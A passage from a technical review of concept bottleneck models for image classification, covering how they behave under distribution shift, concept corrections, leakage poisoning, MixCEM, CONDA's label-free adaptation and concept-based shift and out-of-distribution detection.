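Training the concept detectors on separate images is another way to stop them from learning each class's list, and it worked for KnoBo on medical images. But the separate images may differ from the ones in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the errors this difference causes on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task was to classify images of single objects into 36 classes.

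The concept detectors of a post-hoc CBM were trained on four kinds of image: single objects from the task itself, groups of objects that all share the concept, groups in which at least one object has it, and abstract patterns. Other CBMs were trained on task images whose concept labels were either wrong at random in 25% of cases or came from a pretrained model. Each CBM had two label heads. One learned from the concept scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

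| Source of concept images or labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Label accuracy, learned head | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Groups, all objects share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Groups, at least one object has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
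| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The detectors trained on abstract patterns were 98% accurate on further patterns but only 77% on the task. The learned head completely masked this gap because it can use any scores that still separate the classes. With the correct rule instead, accuracy fell to 21%.

Concept accuracy can also be misleading. The detectors trained on groups that all share a concept got only 70% of the concepts right on single objects, yet the correct rule reached 99% with them. Their concept directions were almost identical to the ideal ones, so their scores probably ranked the objects correctly, but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place. In contrast, models trained on labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, got 85% of the concepts right, but the correct rule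 did little better than guessing with them. Grounding DINO often failed to find the concepts in these simple drawings, and a model that learns to answer "absent" is right about most concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the difference between random and systematic label errors with a condition on the errors. Let f_j be one of the backbone's features, c the true concept label and c̃ the label used in training. Training on the wrong labels gives the same detector as training on the true ones if

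average of (c̃ − c) × f_j = 0 for every feature j

Random labelling errors tend to average out, but if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, its errors correlate with the features for water, and the detector learns to respond to water. By this reasoning, CUB's class-level labels are a harmful kind of noise, because their errors depend on the species, which can be predicted from the backbone's features.

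Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested their check for mismatched datasets, the classifier trained to tell two sets of images apart. From its error rate ε they compute 2 × (1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. On Elements, this number correlated above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy between the two sets. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, a collection of images with labelled objects, parts and textures, but a comparison of only two datasets is weak evidence that the method works in general.

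### Robots with unfamiliar feet

In SUB, every new attribute has a name in the concept set. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studies new attributes that have no name there. Its benchmark generates pictures of robots with nine body parts, and a known rule divides the robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". Their feet are either pointy or flat and come in ten shapes, only six of which appear in the training set.

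When a single concept recorded whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat, a standard CBM classified 84.5% of test robots correctly, and 92.0% after the experimenters corrected every concept. A deep neural network without a concept layer reached 88%. The experimenters then replaced the single foot concept with six separate ones for the foot shapes seen in training, as an annotator with only those pictures might do. The CBM's accuracy fell to 77.6%, or 85.7% with every concept corrected, which was still lower than that of the network without concepts.

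The cause is the 40% of test robots with unfamiliar feet. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so no correction can show in the label head's input whether their feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of them and 92% of the other robots correctly. With the single foot concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

A bypass did not solve the problem, even though the CEM's embeddings contained the missing information. A classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat 99% of the time, but classifiers trained on familiar feet were only 30 to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The CEM's label head also learns from familiar feet, so it had no reliable way to use that information.

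Small concept errors add up in a second benchmark, where the model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks that must contain every digit once. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, each concept detector's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If errors are independent and occur at rate ε, this share is 1 − (1 − ε)^27, which is 24% at ε = 1% and 56% at ε = 3%.

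The experimenters also let the models pass uncertain boards to a person, aiming for 99% accuracy on the rest. The standard CBM handled 80% of the boards by itself at the higher resolution and 59% at the lower one. A deep neural network without concepts, which had to learn all 27 rules at once, handled less than 5% at either resolution.

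## Correcting a bottleneck after a shift

Passing uncertain inputs to a person, as in the Sudoku test, helps only if the model uses the person's answer well. The model can also correct itself without a person by adjusting its concept layer and label head to fit the unlabelled images it receives after the shift.

### Corrections on noisy images

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated human corrections on damaged photographs. They added salt-and-pepper noise, which changes up to 10% of an image's colour values to zero or to their maximum. They then replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels, a few randomly chosen groups at a time, until they had replaced them all. Besides CUB, they used AwA2, which has photographs of 50 animal species and 85 concepts such as "stripes" and "flippers". AwA2-Incomplete keeps only nine of those concepts.

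The table shows accuracy on AwA2-Incomplete before any correction and after correcting all nine concepts. The last row gives an estimate of how often the nine true concepts alone identify the species.

| Model | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 76.3% | 69.6% | 15.4% | 69.6% |
| ProbCBM | 67.1% | 75.6% | 7.6% | 75.6% |
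| Hybrid CBM | 89.4% | 92.4% | 18.1% | 28.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM with bypass | 89.6% | 97.0% | 18.4% | 76.0% |
| CEM | 90.1% | 96.7% | 17.4% | 35.5% |
| IntCEM | 88.7% | 96.8% | 20.0% | 42.1% |
| MixCEM | 88.7% | 98.5% | 16.7% | 83.7% |
| True concepts alone | – | 76.4% | – | 76.4% |

With every concept corrected, the CEM classifies 97% of clean images correctly but only 35% of noisy ones. The corrections are the same in both cases, so the gap must come from information that bypasses them. In the full AwA2 set, the 85 true concepts are enough to identify every species, yet the CEM classifies only 44.8% of noisy images correctly when given all of them.

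Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A CEM has two vectors for "black cap", one for a bird with the cap and one for a bird without it, and a correction selects between them. The network computes both vectors from the image, so on a clean photograph they carry useful extra detail, such as the shape of the bill. When the photograph is noisy, the vectors take values that were absent from the label head's training, and selecting the right vector does not remove the distortion. The unnamed units of a hybrid CBM have the same problem, since corrections don't change them.

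A plain CBM avoids this because a correction replaces the whole score with exactly 0 or 1. After a full correction, its label head receives the same numbers for clean and noisy images, so its accuracy is necessarily the same on both, at 69.6%. Accuracy after partial correction is more informative. On CUB, the gap between clean and noisy images was 57 points before any correction, 42 after correcting a fifth of the concept groups, 13 after two fifths, and under 4 after three fifths, which is about 17 of the 28 groups for each photograph.

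The amount of poisoning varies a lot between datasets. The post-hoc CBM with a bypass recovered to 76% on noisy AwA2-Incomplete images, but on CUB with 22 concepts it reached only 18%, compared with 77% on clean images.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, found the same weakness separately. They blended inputs with increasing amounts of random noise and corrected only the concepts that the model had got wrong. Plain CBMs responded to the corrections, but CEMs responded very little. To fix this, they train each concept's vectors to cluster around two fixed points, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction then replaces the whole vector with the appropriate fixed point, so the vector no longer depends on the image. They report that corrections then work about as well on noisy inputs as they do in a plain CBM, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stays close to a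 CEM's. However, a fully corrected model has only its named concepts to work from, so it can't use anything else in the image to make up for missing ones.

### A minimum standard for corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that whenever someone corrects a model, it should be at least as accurate as a classifier that sees only the correction. Suppose three equally common species have a black cap, and a birdwatcher tells the model only that the bird in a photograph has one. A classifier given that fact without the photograph would be right a third of the time. The model has both, so it should be right at least that often, however bad the photograph is.

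They call this property bounded intervenability. For any set S of corrected concepts, with true values c_S, and any test distribution, it requires

average of P_model(y | x, c_S) on test data ≥ average of P(y | c_S) on the original data

where y is the correct label and x the image. The right-hand side describes the best possible classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. In practice, the small baseline network from the TravelingBirds test approximates it, after training on true concepts with a random quarter of them hidden.

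This estimate of the bound is sometimes too low. On CelebA, a face dataset where the task is to predict one of 256 very unevenly sized classes from six named attributes, the small network scored 0.42% with no concepts known, which is worse than always guessing the most common class. With all six attributes known, it scored 54.8%. ProbCBM also has only the six attributes to work with after a full correction, and it scored 63.0%, so the true upper limit must be at least that high.

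A model can also fail the test without leakage poisoning. The plain CBM does so on AwA2-Incomplete, with 69.6% against a bound of 76.4%, and on CUB with 22 concepts, with 79.6% against 87.6%. On clean AwA2-Incomplete images, correcting its concepts lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%. The likely reason is ordinary leakage, since the corrections erased any extra information in the nine concept scores. An independently trained head should be less affected.

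A person can correct a plain CBM on any input, but if it has few concepts, its accuracy starts low and stays limited by them. On clean AwA2-Incomplete images, it is 13 points less accurate than an ordinary dense network (76.3% against 89.3%). A CEM closes that gap, but corrections lose much of their effect on noisy images.

### How MixCEM limits its bypass

MixCEM tries to keep the bypass for familiar images and shrink it for unfamiliar ones. It represents each concept with two kinds of vector. The global vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", are the same for every image. The residual vectors come from the image and can carry whatever the named concepts miss. For "present", the model combines them as

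v = g + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

where g is the global vector, r(x) the residual, and p the predicted probability that the concept is present. H(p) is the entropy of that prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the model is certain either way and 1 when p is one half. The formula for "absent" is the same, but with its own two vectors.

If the model gives "black cap" a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 and the residual keeps 71% of its size. At 0.6, the entropy is 0.97, so the residual keeps only 3% and the concept's global vector makes up almost all of its representation. Without a correction, the label head receives a mixture of the "present" and "absent" vectors, weighted by p and 1 − p. If a birdwatcher confirms the cap, the model uses only the "present" vector. The residual in that vector is still scaled by the model's original uncertainty,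 so the correction does not bring back the distorted information.

This relies on entropy being a sign of unfamiliar input. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked that on CUB, where a CEM's concept predictions were clearly more uncertain for noisy photographs than clean ones. They also calibrate MixCEM's probabilities on validation data after training, so that a prediction of 0.95 is right about 95% of the time. But calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee calibration on others. If a model predicts a blue crown on the yellow-crowned jay with high confidence, the entropy is low and the residual passes through almost in full. The same could happen with a familiar background behind an unfamiliar bird, which may partly explain why older designs beat MixCEM on the complete version of TravelingBirds before any correction.

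Training also encourages the model to predict without its residuals. One term of the loss measures how well the global vectors alone predict the label when the true concepts select them. The model also drops residuals at random during training, and at test time it averages its predictions over 50 such random selections. The loss term seems to matter most. Corrections worked less well on both clean and noisy images when the term had a small weight. They worked well at its normal weight, even in a model that had no separate penalty for wrong concepts. All the ablations keep the entropy factor, so it is hard to tell how much that factor contributes to the improvement.

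### Where MixCEM gains and where it misses

After a full correction on noisy AwA2-Incomplete images, MixCEM beats the CEM by 48 points and IntCEM by 42. It also beats the estimate for the true concepts alone by 7 points, so it gets useful information from the noisy image as well as from the nine corrected concepts. On CUB with 22 concepts, it scores 90.4%, compared with 44.6% for the CEM and 78.0% for IntCEM.

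Combining the image with a person's corrections helps most after a few corrections. On noisy CUB photographs with the full concept set, MixCEM identified the species 17% of the time without corrections. By the estimate above, the true values of a fifth of the concept groups alone identify it about 9% of the time. When a person corrected that fifth, MixCEM's accuracy was 62%, compared with 38% for the plain CBM and 33% for the CEM.

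Other kinds of damage gave similar results. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, with every concept corrected, MixCEM led the CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points. Another experiment changed the source of the images. Models learned to judge whether 11 handwritten digits add up to more than a quarter of the maximum, with five of the digits as concepts, and were then tested on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above ProbCBM's.

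Without human corrections, MixCEM is only slightly more robust than the CEM. On CUB with 22 concepts and 5% noise, it classified 29.69% of birds correctly, compared with 24.08% for the CEM. Both had scored about 74.5% on clean photographs. But on noisy AwA2-Incomplete images, MixCEM did slightly worse than the CEM until the corrections began.

MixCEM also fell below its bound on two datasets. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it scored 48.8% against a bound of 63.9% with a fifth of the concepts corrected, and was still 2.5 points short with all of them corrected. Every other model also fell short on these images, and the plain CBM beat MixCEM by about 3 points on average across all stages of correction. On CelebA, MixCEM was up to 8 points below the bound when between two fifths and four fifths of the concepts were corrected.

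Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame noisy concept labels, which come from CLIP on CIFAR-10 and from subjective human judgments on CelebA. They also cite MixCEM's final accuracy on noisy CelebA images, 62.5% against a bound of 54.8%, as evidence that the model exploits useful information beyond the concepts. But ProbCBM reached 63.0% on the same test with only the concepts, which undercuts that argument. The argument does hold on AwA2-Incomplete, where MixCEM reached 83.7% and ProbCBM 75.6%.

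### What a real person could correct

The simulated person in these experiments knows the correct value of every concept, however noisy the image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can correct a concept if damage to the image has made it unrecognisable, and that MixCEM's protection may fail in such cases.

AwA2, like CUB, gives every image of a species the same concept labels. AwA2's concepts include whether an animal is smart, smelly or nocturnal, and the nine in the incomplete version include "fierce" and "solitary". A photograph doesn't show whether an animal is solitary, so a person would have to recognise the species first, and could then simply name it. The simulation also supplies the colour of a leg hidden behind a branch. These results therefore show that a model can use accurate answers on a damaged image, but they probably overstate how many such answers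 a person could give.

The case for correcting concepts is stronger when they are easier to judge than the label, as with bone spurs in a knee X-ray. A radiologist may recognise a spur in a grainy image and still want help with the grade. But corrections take the expert's time, and each one changes a single prediction without changing the model, so the next grainy X-ray needs its own corrections.

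### Adapting without labels

*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the bottleneck automatically to each batch of unlabelled images from the new setting before predicting the batch's labels. The backbone stays frozen. The method doesn't need the original training images, but it does need the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class.

Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift by their effect on an ideal bottleneck. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, should leave the distribution of concept scores unchanged. A concept-level shift, such as a new background, changes the concept scores but should leave the predicted labels unchanged. A real bottleneck can fall short in three ways, and CONDA has a component to address each.

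| Failure | Example | Component that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept scores are not robust | Noise lowers the black-cap score | Adjust the concept directions until the scores resemble those seen in training |
| The label head is not robust | Water still counts towards "waterbird" when the background no longer fits | Refit the head's weights, keeping them sparse |
| The concept set is incomplete | No concept describes the bird itself | Add a few new concepts with their own weights |

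All three components need labels, which the new images lack. CONDA therefore adapts the interpretable bottleneck using pseudo-labels, which are guesses from dense models, treated as correct. It takes one guess from zero-shot CLIP (or a medical equivalent) and one from a linear probe trained on the original data, and keeps whichever is more confident.

The first component compares each image's concept scores with the stored statistics. It minimises

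log(D_own / D_other)

where D_own is the squared distance to the typical scores of the image's pseudo-labelled class, measured relative to their spread, and D_other is the average distance to the other classes. A second term stops the concept directions from moving too far from their original positions.

In an invented example with one concept and two species, goldfinches in the training set have black-cap scores around 0.8 and warblers around 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A noisy goldfinch scores 0.6, which is two standard deviations from its own class and four from the other, so the loss is log(4/16), or −1.39. Turning the black-cap direction slightly so that the score rises to 0.7 lowers the loss to log(1/25), or −3.22, which is the intended repair. But if the pseudo-label is "warbler", the loss starts at log(16/4), or +1.39, and falls as the score drops, so the method trains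 the concept layer to give a capped bird a low black-cap score.

The third component resembles a bypass, but it uses new concept directions that the method tries to keep interpretable. The method penalises directions that overlap with existing concepts and rewards those that fit a group of similar images. A CLIP-based captioner then tries to name each direction.

### What adaptation gained

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on three bottlenecks: a post-hoc CBM, a label-free CBM, and one that learns unnamed concepts by maximising accuracy. The shifts were mild corruption of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reversed backgrounds in Waterbirds, new surroundings for cats and dogs in MetaShift, and a new hospital in Camelyon17. In this version of Waterbirds, background and bird match in every training image and in no test image. The table gives class-averaged accuracy on the shifted data before and after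 adaptation.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 81.2% → 84.6% | 89.8% → 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% → 53.9% | 52.2% → 54.8% | 72.3% → 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 46.2% → 62.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% |
| MetaShift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 83.7% → 93.9% | 90.5% → 93.8% |
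| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 91.8% → 93.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |

Before adaptation, the post-hoc CBM lost far more accuracy than the linear probe on Waterbirds, falling from 97.8% to 32.0% while the probe fell from 97.4% to 54.1%. This is the opposite of the TravelingBirds result. It happened because the concepts came from general categories of nature, colour and texture and included no bird parts, so the bottleneck could base its predictions on little except the background.

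CONDA's headline improvement of 28 points is for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, which has two classes. The adapted model reaches 61%, about the same as zero-shot CLIP, which had no training on the task. In most rows, the adapted bottlenecks end up close to the better of the two dense models that supply the pseudo-labels, whether they started above or below it. CONDA seems mainly to make a bottleneck agree with those models. This helps when the bottleneck is worse than they are, but it hurts the learned-concept model on the CIFAR datasets and Camelyon17, where that model was better than they were before adaptation.

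The linear probe used as a teacher was probably well below the accuracy it could have reached. A linear bottleneck is in effect a linear probe, yet on clean CIFAR-100 images the learned-concept model scored 83.9% and the probe 66.7%. A better-trained probe might have supplied better pseudo-labels and avoided some of the harm.

The ablations for the post-hoc CBM suggest that the components address different faults. On corrupted images and on Camelyon17, adjusting the concept directions alone worked better than using all three components. When the surroundings changed, refitting the label head alone worked about as well as the full method or better, while adjusting the concept directions had little effect and could even reduce accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) report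 that accuracy on the worse of the two Waterbirds classes fell almost to zero when only the concept directions could change and they were weakly constrained.

The new concepts added little accuracy. In one comparison, they raised the adapted post-hoc CBM from 94.0% to 94.6% on MetaShift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on noisy CIFAR-10 images. On Waterbirds, however, the captioner named three of the five new concepts "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which the original list lacked.

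### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

CONDA's corruption tests use severity 2 out of 5. Choi and colleagues explain that severity 5 hurt the backbone so badly that its pseudo-labels were useless. They show what happens then with MetaShift images under the strongest Gaussian noise, where zero-shot accuracy was 70.5% and the probe's 83.5%. The post-hoc CBM scored 89.0% without adaptation. Adjusting its concept directions lowered this to 62.0%, refitting its head to 71.3%, and doing both to 67.6%. On the worse of the two classes, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 39.8% with both. (The same model had scored 84.5% on MetaShift without the noise, so the two sets of runs may not be directly comparable.)

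An unsuitable backbone also limits the method. With MedCLIP, which was trained on chest X-rays, the linear probe correctly classified only 68.4% of the Camelyon17 tissue images from the new hospital. Adaptation raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 67.4% to 67.6%.

Better pseudo-labels, produced by comparing each image with similar ones, raised the adapted post-hoc CBM from 84.4% to 90.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 53.9% to 61.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100, but only from 60.7% to 62.8% on Waterbirds. To estimate an upper limit, Choi and colleagues also adapted the model with the true labels, which gave 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is far above the model's 66.0% on clean images. The model adapts to each batch and then predicts the same batch, so its predictions can partly reproduce the true labels it was given, and the real upper limit must be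 lower.

The results support adapting when the dense teachers are more accurate than the bottleneck, but in use, nobody would know whether they are without labelled images from the new setting. With a few labels per class, the medical repair by He and colleagues, which doesn't depend on pseudo-labels, is an option. Removing unstable concepts, as Zhang and colleagues did, requires examples of the damage instead.

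### Locating the fault

Correcting concepts can show how much of a model's error comes from each of its parts, which is hard to do with a dense network. The plain CBM misclassified 84.6% of the noisy AwA2-Incomplete images. Correcting every concept removed 54.2 points of that error, so those points came from the concept scores. About 23.6 points would remain even with the best possible label head, because the nine true concepts don't distinguish all the species. The remaining 6.7 points or so come from the label head's poor use of the concepts. Given these figures, a developer would improve the concept layer first, then add concepts, and work on the head last.

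This calculation needs concept labels for only a sample of shifted images. It also works only if the model has no bypass. In the CEM, errors that remain after a full correction could come from the label head or from the distorted vectors, and the concept scores don't distinguish the two.

For a single image, the person still has to find the wrong concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues combined MixCEM with IntCEM's training method, which learns an order for asking about concepts. On the CUB tasks, asking in that order worked much better than asking at random, and on shifted images it gave the best results of any model they compared. The order starts with the concepts whose answers would help most, which may not be the ones the model has wrong.

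CONDA's three failure types could support a similar diagnosis, since the component that helps most indicates which part has failed. But measuring which component helps most requires true labels. Without them, CONDA runs all three components and doesn't identify which part failed. The comparison also leaves out a linear probe adapted on the same pseudo-labels, so it can't show whether the readable layer made adaptation more effective.

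The readable layer makes it possible to inspect what the adaptation changed. Before adaptation on Waterbirds, land concepts counted towards "landbird" and not towards "waterbird". Afterwards, they counted towards "waterbird" as well. Choi and colleagues compare this to a person correcting the model, but a person who understood the task would more likely remove the weight on land altogether. CONDA has partly replaced the old coincidence between bird and background with the new one, and it may fail again if the backgrounds change back. Readers can see this problem in the new weights but not in the accuracy figures, which show only an improvement.

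## Detecting a shift from concept scores

Someone has to notice a problem before they can correct or adapt a model. A developer can monitor a CBM's concept scores without labels, but a dense model's class probabilities and features are just as easy to monitor. Concept scores are therefore worth the effort only if they give an earlier or more reliable warning.

A warning system can try to detect whether a batch of new images comes from a different population than a reference batch, detect whether a single image is unlike the training images, or predict whether the model's answer for a single image is wrong. Studies of detection often address only one of these problems, and most of the literature calls the second one OOD detection. The problems can occur separately. If a skin clinic starts to see twice as many melanomas, the population has shifted even though each image may look familiar. A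 blurred photograph of a goldfinch may be unlike the training images and still get the right label, and a model can misclassify a sharp photograph from its own training distribution.

### One test per concept

*Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to detect population shifts with a CBM. The method builds on black-box shift detection, which compares an ordinary classifier's outputs on the old and new images. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) had found black-box shift detection to be the best of several methods.

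The concept version scores every concept on both batches and then tests each concept separately, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative score distributions. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both batches came from the same population. The method reports a shift if any concept's p-value is low enough, and it lists the concepts whose scores changed.

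The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. With a 5% threshold and independent tests, it is 14% for three concepts and over 99% for CUB's 112. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the threshold by the number of tests.

Suppose the toy CBM introduced at the start scores 100 reference photographs and 100 new ones, and 30% of the reference black-cap scores are below 0.5, compared with 55% of the new ones. If the gap is no larger at any other score, the test statistic is 0.25. With three concepts, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017.

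| Concept | Largest gap | p-value | Shifted? | Concept shift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cap | 0.25 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.47 |
| Yellow breast | 0.20 | 0.037 | No | 0.38 |
| Hooked beak | 0.08 | 0.91 | No | 0.15 |

Yellow breast would have counted as shifted without the correction. The last column shows how much each concept moved relative to the others, which Wijaya and colleagues measure by dividing the concept's test statistic by the sum of all the statistics. These scores always add up to 1, so some concept has the highest score even when nothing has shifted.

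A longer concept list makes the test moderately less sensitive. With 100 images in each batch, the smallest gap that triggers an alarm is about 0.22 for three concepts, 0.29 for 112 and 0.35 for the 4,505 concepts of the label-free ImageNet model.

### Simple shapes and two kinds of classifier

Wijaya and colleagues used two datasets of computer-generated images. dSprites shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, and the task was to name the shape. The concepts were shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. 3dshapes shows a coloured object in a room, and the task was to identify one of 32 combinations of shape and scale. Its concepts also included the object's orientation and the colours of the floor, wall and object.

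The shifts included Gaussian noise, translation, rotation, shear, zoom, the removal of images from one class, and a change in how often some concept value occurred. Wijaya and colleagues call this last change "concept shift", which is not the usual meaning of the term. Most of the shifts came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the new images, in batches of 10 to 10,000.

The detection rates are reported only as plotted curves. For medium-strength shifts on dSprites, the concept tests detected changes in scale and position. Tests on the black-box classifier's predicted classes never detected them, and tests on its class probabilities did so only in some cases with large batches. When the shift affected the shape itself, the two methods performed about equally well. The pattern was similar on 3dshapes.

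Rabanser and colleagues do give figures for the black-box test, though on harder images (handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10). Averaged over all their simulated shifts, tests on the class probabilities detected 47% of shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. They detected 63% of strong noise shifts from 100 images, but only 10% of weak noise shifts even from 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the two batches apart, as Schmalwasser and colleagues did to compare datasets. This method detected 21% of shifts from 100 images and 67% from 10,000.

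The concept tests' advantage on dSprites probably comes from extra labels rather than the bottleneck. The black-box classifier was trained only on shape labels, while the concept layer was trained on labels for all five concepts, and the test does not use the label head. A dense network that also predicted scale and position should detect the same shifts. Wijaya and colleagues also did not test the shape classifier's internal features, which may have contained some information about scale and position.

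Many of the additional alarms were also for harmless shifts. The shape classifier was 100% accurate on held-out images of all sizes, so changing how often each size occurs could hardly have lowered its accuracy. An alarm about this change would be a false alarm for someone who monitors only accuracy, though it might still be useful to someone planning what data to collect next.

Harmless shifts are common in real data too. Rabanser and colleagues found one between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which differ in how the sixes slant. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of about 0.00006 after correcting for 784 pixels, but the shift did not harm the classifier. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they have a person label the new images that look least like the old ones, then check the model's accuracy on those. This requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of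 the images.

### Naming the wrong concept

Wijaya and colleagues' method usually identified the right concept when the vocabulary included the concept that had shifted. Translating the images produced high scores for horizontal and vertical position, and removing images of one shape produced a high score for shape.

The concept names were less helpful when none of them described the shift. Shearing the images mostly affected the rotation concept. Gaussian noise affected all the concepts, especially scale and rotation, even though it did not resize or rotate the shapes. The alarm was correct, but someone who took the names literally would look for the wrong problem.

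The concept shift score has another weakness when the tests use predicted concept values instead of probabilities. Wijaya and colleagues then use a chi-squared test, whose statistic tends to be larger for concepts with more possible values. By their formula, even with no shift on dSprites, rotation (40 values) would get about 36% of the total and shape (three values) about 2%. P-values are a safer guide to which concepts shifted.

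*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) uses internal components of CLIP to track how the cars in a dataset of natural photographs change by model year. The components' activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the true share of yellow cars and 0.71 with the true share of convertibles. CLIP is a dense model, so useful concept monitoring does not require a bottleneck.

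### How GlanceNets reject an image

Population tests cannot show whether to trust the model on a particular image. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) introduced GlanceNets, concept-based models with a built-in check for this. An encoder turns the image into concept scores and, optionally, some unnamed factors. The label head uses only the concept scores, while a decoder reconstructs the image from the scores and any unnamed factors. Training also gives each class a prototype, a typical point in the space of scores.

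The model rejects an image if the decoder's redrawn version differs too much from the original, or if the image's concept scores are too far from every prototype. Marconato and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of the training images, so the two checks together accept at least 90%. In their example, a model trained on fours and fives rejects a three because its scores are far from both prototypes, and an eight because the decoder redraws it badly.

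They used the same two digits to measure leakage. The model first learned the concepts "4" and "5" from images of those digits alone. A new classifier then used the two concept scores to tell whether other digits were odd or even. The scores should not help with this task, so any accuracy above 50% indicates leakage. They report leakage on a scale from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect accuracy). It was about 28% for an ordinary CBM, which corresponds to 64% accuracy, and about 2% for a GlanceNet.

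The improvement came from the rejections, and the concepts themselves still leaked. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the experimenters gave each rejected image a random label. Without the rejection step, leakage was about 30%. If the remaining 15% of images leaked at that rate, the total would be 4.5%, so the random labels alone would account for most of the reduction.

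A second experiment used dSprites images in which the training shapes stayed near the centre and the test shapes moved towards the corners. The model had concepts for shape, size and rotation but none for position. It rejected almost all the test images, mainly because the decoder reconstructed them poorly. The reconstruction check compares the pixels of the input and the decoder's output, so it can detect a change for which the model has no concept.

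Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models, but not with standard out-of-distribution detectors. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) says that GlanceNets need a moderate number of concept annotations, which may be hard to obtain.

### Comparisons with standard detectors

*CORE* (2026) divides many of the usual detectors for dense models into two groups. Some use the class scores, such as maximum softmax probability, which flags an image when the highest class probability is low. Others use the features. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the features, and k-nearest-neighbour distance measures how far they are from those of similar training images. Detectors that use class scores miss any information in the features that the classifier's weights discard,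 so they don't flag an unfamiliar image if its prediction is confident.

A fair test of the concept layer would run the same detector on the concept scores and on the backbone's features, but no published CBM study appears to have done this. In the closest study, *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) compared four detectors on the same concept scores. They removed a fifth of the classes before training the concept layer and the label heads, tested whether the detectors flagged images of those classes, and repeated this for each fifth.

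The paper's detector, FERL, is a label head made of soft if-then rules about the concepts. For each rule, it records the typical values of the concepts that the rule does not use, so it can flag those with unusual values. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling unseen classes from familiar ones, and the share of images from unseen classes that the detector rejected at a threshold chosen on familiar classes.

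| Detector on concept scores | CUB, AUROC | CUB, rejected | AwA2, AUROC | AwA2, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | 0.682 | 10.2% | 0.862 | 57.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.702 | 13.5% | 0.880 | 56.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.705 | 13.6% | 0.882 | 53.2% |
| Isolation forest | 0.588 | 8.5% | 0.818 | 39.1% |

On CUB, even the best detector accepted more than 86% of birds from unseen species as familiar. An unfamiliar bird probably shares most of its attributes with some familiar species, whereas an unfamiliar mammal in AwA2 has a more distinctive combination. FERL performed close to the distance-based detectors and can also identify which concepts are unusual. These results cannot show whether any of the detectors would have done better on the backbone's features.

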